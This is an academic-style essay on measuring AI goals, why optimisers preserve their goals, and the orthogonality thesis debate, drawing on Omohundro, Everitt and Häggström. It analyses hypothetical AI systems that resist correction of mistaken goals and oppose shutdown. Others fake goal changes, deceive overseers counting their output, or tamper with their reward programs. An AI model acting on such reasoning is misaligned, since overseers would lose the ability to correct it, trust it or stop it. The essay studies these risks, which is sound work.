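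Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since they based the measure on Dennett's idea that goals are whatever helps us to predict. Once we have fixed the mouse, the corridor and the utility function, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score of 0.19. Speed can also be measured even though it depends on a frame of reference. The criticism is a bigger problem for anyone who calls a system goal-directed without saying towards what, or who takes a low score as proof that a system has no goals.

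Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures in some cases, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions fit. They would rather put many agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. They are also sceptical of attempts to find goals by probing a model's internals.

### Behaviour in new situations

MEG describes a system's behaviour in the situations where it has been observed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the environment. A goal that fits the observed behaviour perfectly may also stop fitting when conditions change.

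*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023) uses such changes as its test of agency. An agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock stuck in a pipe may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The twitching robot also fails this test. MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring MEG under similar interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them. But they criticise the method in *Discovering Agents* because it requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, and whether the same mouse counts as an agent depends on those labels.

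Even a long record of behaviour can leave an agent's goals and beliefs unclear. Suppose two mice have always gone towards yellow cheese, one because it wants cheese and the other because it likes yellow. Their past behaviour is the same, but only the second will go towards a lemon. Two mice may also both want cheese but expect to find it in different ways, one by smell and the other by looking for the brightest corner. If the cheese has always been in the brightest corner, nobody can tell these mice apart until it is somewhere else.

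Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so a more exact prediction requires other evidence, such as how the system works inside or how its developers trained it. This limit matters most for safety, because people want to know what a system will do in situations too dangerous to test.

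*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. For very general agents, this supports the assumption that Bellot and colleagues make. But knowing an agent's model of the world isn't enough to tell what it wants, since a mouse that always flees from cheese needs to know where the cheese is just as much as one that always finds it.

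## Why an optimiser with a fixed goal tends to keep it

Knowing what an agent wants makes it possible to predict what it will do next year only if it still wants the same thing then. Many writers on AI expect a capable optimiser to keep its goal. They count goal preservation, an agent's tendency to resist changes to its final goal, among the instrumental goals useful to nearly all agents.

The argument for this is a calculation. Suppose an agent with the utility function U has the chance to adopt a different one, U′. It still has U when it decides, so it makes the change only if

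E[U | adopt U′] > E[U | keep U]

where E[U | …] is the expected value of U given that choice. The agent has to think about U′ to predict how it would behave after the change, but it scores the results by U.

An AI that runs a factory might have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it keeps this goal, it has a 0.9 chance of making 10 million paperclips and a 0.1 chance of making none. If it switches to the goal of making thumbtacks, it will make 40 million thumbtacks but only 50,000 paperclips, which it will use for its invoices.

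| | Expected paperclips (U) | Expected thumbtacks (U′) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 9 million | 0 |
| Adopt the thumbtack goal | 50,000 | 40 million |

The AI may know that it would be very successful at making thumbtacks, but it keeps its goal because doing so will lead to 9 million paperclips rather than 50,000. If it had started with the thumbtack goal, it would have refused to switch to paperclips for the same reason. This reasoning favours keeping whichever goal the agent has first, and gives no reason to think that the goal is good.

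In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want, so before the change it has a strong reason to protect its utility function. Omohundro also expects such agents to study themselves closely before they rewrite their own code, since a small mistake in the goal would affect everything they did afterwards. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the argument to a chess robot, which would resist learning to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

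Goal preservation has held up better than some other supposedly convergent goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies agents with randomly chosen desires, as Tarsney does, and finds a bias towards keeping those desires, but none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The bias is weak. Agents are more likely to keep their desires than if they chose at random, but not necessarily likely to keep them overall.

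The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable, narrow final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

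### When the old goal favours a new one

The same calculation sometimes favours changing the goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Pretending to obey won't work, because the captor can read the maximiser's source code. Obeying yields 10¹⁷ paperclips rather than none, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

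The maximiser would obey even if it hardly trusted the captor. Suppose it expects 9 million paperclips if the threat is not carried out, and thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the threat is a bluff and only one chance in a million that the captor will build the heap. Refusing is then worth about 8.9 million paperclips on average, and obeying is worth 100 billion.

Häggström notes that the result holds if the agent considers what its choice would cause (causal decision theory) or what it would be evidence for (evidential decision theory). It seems not to hold under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach whose supporters want agents to be immune to this sort of blackmail. If blackmailers can tell that an agent will never give in, they have little reason to threaten it.

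An agent may also accept payment to change its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a system that had become very poor might agree to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. If our factory would otherwise close after another 10,000 paperclips, and the marketer's money would let it make 500,000 while also advertising shampoo, the AI should take the money.

Bargaining can give an optimiser subtler reasons to change its goal. Suppose an AI wants to maximise its paperclips, and a supplier, Alice, can deliver enough wire for 1,000 in return for 200 of them. Once the AI has the wire, it will do better by keeping all 1,000. Alice foresees this and doesn't deliver. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 500 paperclips, cheating will be worth only 500 to it and paying will be worth 800. Alice can then trust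 it, and it ends up with 800 paperclips instead of none. Resolving to pay wouldn't have been enough, because once the AI had the wire it would have had no reason to keep the resolution.

Threats work in a similar way. An agent that visibly values revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, may deter an attack. Or suppose two agents will get $100 if they can agree how to split it and nothing if they can't. If one of them has made itself hate any share below $80, the other does best to accept $20, but if both have done this, neither gets anything.

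These changes help an AI only if other agents can see its goal, at least in part, and respond to it. An AI that could fake the change without being caught would do better to fake it. If an AI were so powerful that it had nothing to gain or fear from others, it wouldn't need to change its goal or fake a change.

A series of such changes can also end very badly by the standard of the first goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 10 million of each product, while peace would bring 50 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. Peace scores 25 million by their shared goal and war scores 10 million, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser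 now works to rid the world of paperclips, although each change was the better choice by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that any later change must score well by its original goal, but then its ally might have trusted it less.

An agent can also have reason to let its goal change when no other agents are involved. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. With nine presses, the agent can press left five times by letting its goal switch back and forth, whereas protecting its original goal would mean never pressing left. Omohundro gives two more cases, which he considers obscure or unlikely: a utility function that refers to itself, and one that takes up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts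 it doesn't expect to use.

An optimiser can reason about its goals in sophisticated ways and even replace them, but only if it judges that the replacement serves the goal it already has. When the paperclip maximiser considers whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, it calculates how many paperclips would result, not whether ecosystems are worth preserving. The would-be surgeon can ask whether surgery is worth wanting, and she can decide that it isn't without having to show that giving it up will lead to more surgery. She is reflecting on ends, which means reasoning about whether a final goal is worth having. The optimiser's calculation about whether to keep its goal doesn't include this kind of reasoning.

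### Scoring the future by present or future goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. In their model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

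Their example is a generally intelligent AI that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether it made a legal move and whether either side has just won. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that equals 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent, which evaluate this opportunity differently:

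- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if the modification would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and correctly predicts how the modification would change its moves.

Suppose the AI expects an average reward of 0.5 per step if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops caring. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10, so the expected totals from the next step onwards are 5 if it keeps trying and 1 if it stops caring.

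| Agent | Keep the goal | Use the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues point out that the hedonistic agent would use the bug even if it correctly predicted its own later moves. It would know that it was going to lose more games, but it would score those losses by the new utility function, under which every position is perfect. The realistic agent differs only in that it scores the same predicted losses by its current utility function, under which they are still losses.

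The ignorant agent judges outcomes by the right standard but doesn't foresee what the modification would do. It might damage its own circuits by accident, or accept a new policy that plays terribly. The hedonistic agent worries Everitt and colleagues more, because in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and it might be hard to stop.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually meets. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent's best action included installing a successor policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent could have taken the same action in the world but kept its original policy, and it would have done at least as well after every observation and better after that one. Since the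 model gives every observation some chance of occurring, keeping the original policy has a higher expected utility, so installing the successor can't have been part of the best action.

An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one of an agent's best policies does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. The new theorem shows that all of a realistic agent's best policies, however the agent breaks ties, make only harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices.

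This theorem is compatible with Häggström's ultimatum, in which a perfectly rational agent gives up its goal, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption excludes the captor, Alice and anyone else who reads the agent's goal and responds to it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the chess AI could tamper with the program that sends its rewards and stop playing chess while leaving its utility function intact.

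A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one, so it would resist designers who tried to correct an error in its goal. If the designers had intended its utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that didn't learn.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Whether it would be irrational for an agent to give up a goal is disputed, even when the agent has nothing to gain from the change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that it would not be. Being rational about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. Before the agent abandons a goal, it hasn't yet failed to reach that goal, and afterwards the goal is no longer one of its ends. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more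 likely to achieve it, and denies only that rationality about means requires the agent to keep it.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* used a simplified example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting a necessary means to it.

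If Marian maximises expected utility, the critic is right. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 to her, any other wall is worth 0, and pressing the button gives her a 0.9 chance of finishing. Not pressing it then lowers her expected utility by 0.9, judged by the only standard she has when she decides. But Rhyss defines a goal more loosely, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and this definition doesn't imply that the agent must judge tomorrow's results by today's goal.

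Another commenter contrasted an agent that adds up the value of all future states by its present goal with one that values each state by the goal it will have at that time. These are essentially the realistic and hedonistic agents. Rhyss replied that the paper isn't about hedonistic agents, since abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything. But the commenter knew of no satisfactory formal design for an agent that neither protects its goal nor wants to swap it for an easier one. The paper therefore weakens the claim that any rational agent must preserve its goals, but it doesn't weaken the argument as applied to agents that score the whole future by their present utility function.

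### Explicit goals, foresight and control

The agent can make this calculation only if it has a goal to judge the results by. The behaviour of Shah's twitching robot fits a utility function, but the robot doesn't consult one, so it would resist reprogramming only if its list of movements happened to include resistance. Omohundro expects a system whose goals are implicit in its algorithms to make them explicit, so that its later versions serve them. If its drives conflict, though, it will have to decide how much weight to give each, and its past behaviour may not settle this, so the goal it then protects would be partly new. An agent with a preferential gap between the results of keeping its goal and those of changing it prefers neither, and might let the change happen.

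The agent also needs accurate foresight. Everitt and colleagues' reassuring result assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the result doesn't extend to agents with limited rationality. They consider agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have an inaccurate model of the world, discount the future at the wrong rate, or start with values slightly different from human ones. Self-modification can make such agents perform exponentially worse, and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them. Errors can compound because each version of the agent chooses the next, so an agent may lose its goal even if it tries to keep it at every step. For example, if every version made mistakes 10 per cent more often than the one before, an error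 rate of 1 per cent would pass 10 per cent after 25 modifications.

Finally, the goal has to control what the agent does. If the factory AI would make 9 million paperclips whichever goal its code contained, both sides of the calculation would be equal and it would have no reason to protect the goal. It would instead have reason to protect whatever produced the paperclips. Control can also fail if the goal refers to the wrong thing. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to maximise the count of its wins stored in an internal register. The robot could keep this goal forever and never play another game, since it is easier to increase the number directly.

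Everitt and colleagues model only the changes that an agent makes to itself. Developers who retrain a system can change its goal without giving it a choice, so its preference for the old goal matters only if the system can influence the training.

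## The objection that optimisers never ask whether their goal is worth pursuing

An optimiser that considers changing its goal judges the change by its current goal. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine far more intelligent than people would judge its goals only in this way. People sometimes ask whether their goals are worth having, so a machine that outdid them at every kind of thinking should be able to ask too. If that is right, it casts doubt on the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which most arguments about dangerous AI rely on.

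### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which does not include choosing good ends.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong adds goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to work out what it wanted. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

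Bostrom's main reason for the orthogonality thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. If Hume is right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, learning more about the world will never give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate people. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become very intelligent without forming them. It might also work so differently from a person that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

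Bostrom also separates intelligence from any richer kind of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

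Armstrong argues from ideal agents. We can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal for AIXI to pursue. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that for some goals AIXI must fail at this task, and that a human society with a strong motive and huge resources would also fail if it worked on the problem for a million years.

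AIXI is an awkward example, because if we rewarded it for each paperclip, it might find it easier to deceive whoever counts them than to make them. Armstrong has a better argument. Suppose we have an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the results of actions, and we attach it to an AI of ordinary human intelligence that wants paperclips. The ordinary AI can ask what each plan would lead to and choose the one that yields the most paperclips, so the pair make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if that ability worked only for certain goals.

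Armstrong also points out that people will do almost anything at gunpoint, without becoming any less intelligent. He suggests combining the roles of gunman and victim in one machine. One part would measure progress towards the goal, and a much cleverer part would work hard to avoid being erased for lack of progress. Whether the whole machine has the goal or merely obeys it depends on what we count as a goal, but the difference would matter little to anyone in its way.

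These arguments support the claim that such minds are possible, but they don't establish which minds people are likely to build. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked. He makes the separate engineering claim that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

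Armstrong's wording is less careful. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that he moves from the claim that such agents can exist to the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Readers could easily take this to mean that a superintelligence is about as likely to have one goal as another, and nothing about oracles or AIXI supports that. Armstrong himself expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Tarsney reads the thesis just as modestly.

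Some opponents hold that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals, perhaps moral ones. Armstrong thinks this very unlikely, because designers who suspected such convergence and wanted a different goal would do all they could to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

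### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon could answer that no amount of skill at chess would be enough. They accept the orthogonality thesis for chess computers. What they dispute is the way writers on AI use it in an argument about existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
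3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true only because "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. To support the first premise, writers describe a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. To support the second, the same writers define intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, which is instrumental intelligence. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

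The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the second, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. They take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. This seems to read too much into the thesis, which is compatible with any amount of reflection. It is only the claim that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine which goal it will have.

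If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful. Go programs already play far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

### From the next move to whether winning matters

To become dangerous, a chess computer would have to consider not only moves but also its electricity supply, its opponents' weaknesses and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, meaning the range of things that the machine treats as relevant. People do this all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or she may realise that she ought to stop playing and deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that a machine could widen its frame from the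 board to the power grid but not a little further, to whether winning matters.

Some proponents of this objection compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

But the line is not arbitrary if the machine's objective determines what is relevant. Electricity is relevant to a chess optimiser because a power cut would make it lose games. Whether chess is worth playing is irrelevant to it, unless considering that question would help it win. The general doesn't cross this line either. She gives up the battle, an instrumental goal, to help win the war, and she would be reflecting on ends only if she asked whether the war was worth winning. The adult who lets the child win is a more promising example of reflecting on ends,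 although a follower of Hume would say that she cared about the child's enjoyment all along.

This answer covers machines that decide what is relevant by consulting an objective, as Deep Blue and AIXI do. People don't obviously work that way, and nobody has shown that every machine able to outwit people would have to. So the frame argument is a fair reason to doubt that general intelligence would always be single-minded, though it doesn't rule out a single-minded superintelligence.

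Müller and Cannon illustrate the supposed line with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. They list 14 thoughts it might have and say that believers in the risk argument allow it only the first four. The table paraphrases those four and some of the others.

| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Some things matter more than my winning at go. |
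| I can't win if someone switches me off. | Other things being equal, it is better to keep a promise. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances, so I should do it. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| | Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. |

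Believers in the argument needn't accept this division. A machine that planned to dominate the world would need to expect people to suffer and object, because they would fight back. Omohundro also expects capable machines to seek consistent goals. The remaining disagreement is about the judgements that some acts or goals are better than others.

### Four explanations for a goal that never changes

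If a superintelligent machine kept a foolish goal, Müller and Cannon see four possible explanations, and Häggström answers each of them.

Häggström rules out the possibility that the machine is unable to reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, including ethical reasoning. His defence of the risk argument therefore doesn't rely on the machine being bad at ethical reasoning.

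Häggström leaves open whether a machine that can reflect on its final goal would ever do so. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, but he is unsure how often it would think about its final one. People step back and consider their lives as a whole more than other animals seem to, and he suggests, in what he admits is wild extrapolation, that a superintelligence might do so even more. How often a machine reflects this way may depend on its design.

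An optimiser might reflect on its goal but never revise it. While a paperclip maximiser is deciding whether to change its goal, it still judges the options by the number of paperclips. This is close to Häggström's view, except that he allows for special cases such as threats and bargains.

Finally, the machine might revise its goal but fail to act on the new one. Häggström rejects this as a contradiction, because he defines a machine's goal as what it acts to achieve. Müller and Cannon have in mind something like weakness of will, where someone knows what is right but doesn't try to do it. Suppose a smoker concludes that she should quit but then lights another cigarette. By Häggström's definition her goal hasn't changed, but she has changed her mind about what it should be, and that is the sort of reflection Müller and Cannon care about. Häggström has to count her conclusion as one more belief,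 which may or may not affect what she does.

Müller and Cannon say that all four explanations conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström replies that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion. On his account, we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try one after another and other people can easily influence us, whereas the paperclip maximiser knows exactly what it wants. As a human approximation, he suggests a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. The example is odd, since few people would take the addict's single-mindedness for clear thinking, and many addicts wish they wanted something else.

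Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers another explanation. Our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Hunger strikers are a difficulty for this suggestion, though one could say that they override the drive without losing it. Dung also argues that people and machines may differ, because training can set a machine's goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning.

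### Better by whose standard?

Müller and Cannon object that some thoughts are inaccessible to the go machine. Häggström distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Every thought in the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all. But greater intelligence can make a claim less strongly accessible. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

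If the go machine doesn't accept that killing all humans has negative utility, that might be because the claim is false, and Häggström argues that for this machine it is. To an agent that only wants to win at go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has a utility of zero. By the same reasoning, keeping a promise is no better than breaking it.

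It is hard to accept that "better" always means "better by my goal". If it did, the go machine and a paperclip maximiser could never disagree about what is better, because they would be talking about different things. The go machine would also mistake the statement that keeping promises is better for a claim about go, which would be a strange error for a superintelligence. People can make moral judgements that aren't about their own goals. A burglar, for example, can agree that burglary is wrong without thinking that it loses him money.

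Häggström foresees the complaint and offers two readings that don't depend on the machine's goal. The claim about killing all humans might mean that doing so would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. He grants that the machine could discover that either is true, but he expects it to reply that it cares about winning at go and to carry on with its plan.

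This second answer is much stronger, and it makes the claim about meaning unnecessary. Häggström needs to assume only that an optimiser *chooses* by its present goal, which is true by definition. The machine can then accept every thought in the table, even that some things matter more than winning at go, and still play go. If so, the disagreement shifts from which thoughts an intelligent machine can have to whether any mind could sincerely accept that something else matters more and remain completely unmoved.

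### Moral truth and moral motivation

Häggström sets out what would have to be true for moral reflection to change the machine's goal:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in his sense of the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Moral internalism: any such agent that knows them must act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He admits that if it holds, most of his reasoning fails, and we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips.

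Moral realism alone does not guarantee that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would act morally. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, such an AI would align with them whatever its designers wanted. But it also observes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that this is why we can deserve praise or blame. If so, a machine could be a genuine moral agent, know the moral law and still break it.

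The orthogonality thesis doesn't require anyone to reject moral realism. It is about which goals a mind can have, and a realist can agree that some possible minds have terrible ones. Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the thesis could say that any goal is as good as any other, so that reflection has nothing to discover. They object that someone who says this can call human extinction a "risk" only by their own ethics, and can't discuss it with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical of moral realism himself and still argues about ethics almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is not a realist but is as certain as realists are that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

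Few specialists seem to hold all the views that the Tall Order requires. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of philosophers working on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If these views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. And many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

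Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and give good advice without ever feeling the slightest inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she really judges that she ought to do what she recommends, because they think a judgement that doesn't motivate isn't a moral judgement. They can make the same point about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but denying that it was sincere wouldn't prevent the deaths.

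Müller and Cannon could reply that if this machine can't make moral judgements, it doesn't exceed people in every domain of interest and so isn't superintelligent. That may be right, but the machine would be no less dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity even if it were better than us in only some strategically important domains.

A further problem with hoping that morality will save us is that we don't know what it would require. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to produce pleasure.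 Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments for human extinction, though they don't endorse it.

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk but does not remove it, because nobody can be certain it is true. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent.

### Whether a machine must learn to be good to become intelligent

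Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closest to showing this. He suggests a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If he is right, designers could not easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

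Railton's model is the human infant. A baby has to trust her eyes and memory before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because she can only get the evidence by using them. She also has to rely on people before she has proof that they deserve it, or she would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust. She also gives trust in return. In their second year, children spontaneously help strangers who have failed to complete a task, and by three or four they resist rules that they consider harmful or unfair. At two, children solve problems on their own about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. Railton attributes much of the difference that appears later to people's willingness to work together and share what they learn.

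He cites studies in which psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses, and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He allows that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well in life, but argues that they exploit a community of knowledge that they couldn't build or sustain.

Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. Between 70 and 80 per cent said they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save five workers. Most said their trust wouldn't change if he had pulled a switch that sent the trolley towards one worker instead of five. Beckoning a man onto the track to his death got almost the same response as pushing him, although it involves no physical force. Railton suggests that moral intuitions draw on the same general models of people that we use to predict what they will do.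 He calls the polls only suggestive.

Dung objects that arguments like this confuse abilities with goals. That is a fair objection to the trolley polls. A paperclip maximiser would also need to know whom people trust, so the polls are evidence about moral understanding, not about what a machine would want. The objection is less fair to the rest of Railton's case. He thinks infants need curiosity and a readiness to cooperate to learn. Those are motives, so he is describing an ability that depends on motives, which is the kind of dependence Dung asks for.

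The argument is weakest on whether a machine would need these motives for their own sake. Armstrong remarks that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once it was no longer useful to do so. A machine can also take advantage of people's cooperation, for example by learning a language from what helpful people have written. A single manipulator could make good use of science, even though a whole society of manipulators might never develop it. Railton describes his account as speculation and doesn't claim that a superintelligence without ethics is impossible.

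*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the broader claim that paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence completely from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. But an evolved animal can have values without being kind, as sharks do. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that a mind can learn without valuing anything, and a paperclip maximiser does value paperclips.

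Dung finds some evidence for the thesis in reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, sensible or not. Systems trained to play video games have found ways to collect rewards by going round in circles indefinitely, which their developers didn't intend. Dung thinks the reward function determines the system's final goal, though training doesn't guarantee that. He leaves open whether a machine could learn the whole range of real-world skills from such a simple reward. If it couldn't, Railton might be right about the machines that people are likely to build, even if he is wrong about some possible ones.

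Language models give this some support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that these models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. On this view, we can't assume that a superintelligence told to make paperclips would take the instruction as literally as the one in the story. This counts against one common route to disaster, in which a machine does exactly what someone carelessly told it to do, but a machine could still understand what people meant and pursue a different goal.

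### How general a dangerous machine has to be

The charge that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses still needs an answer. Häggström says he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Ethical reasoning, for example, would help a paperclip maximiser win people's trust. General intelligence could then be instrumental intelligence that extends to every subject, including ethics. If we read both premises this way, the argument is valid. The second premise is also plausible as a claim about what is possible, unless something like the Tall Order is true.

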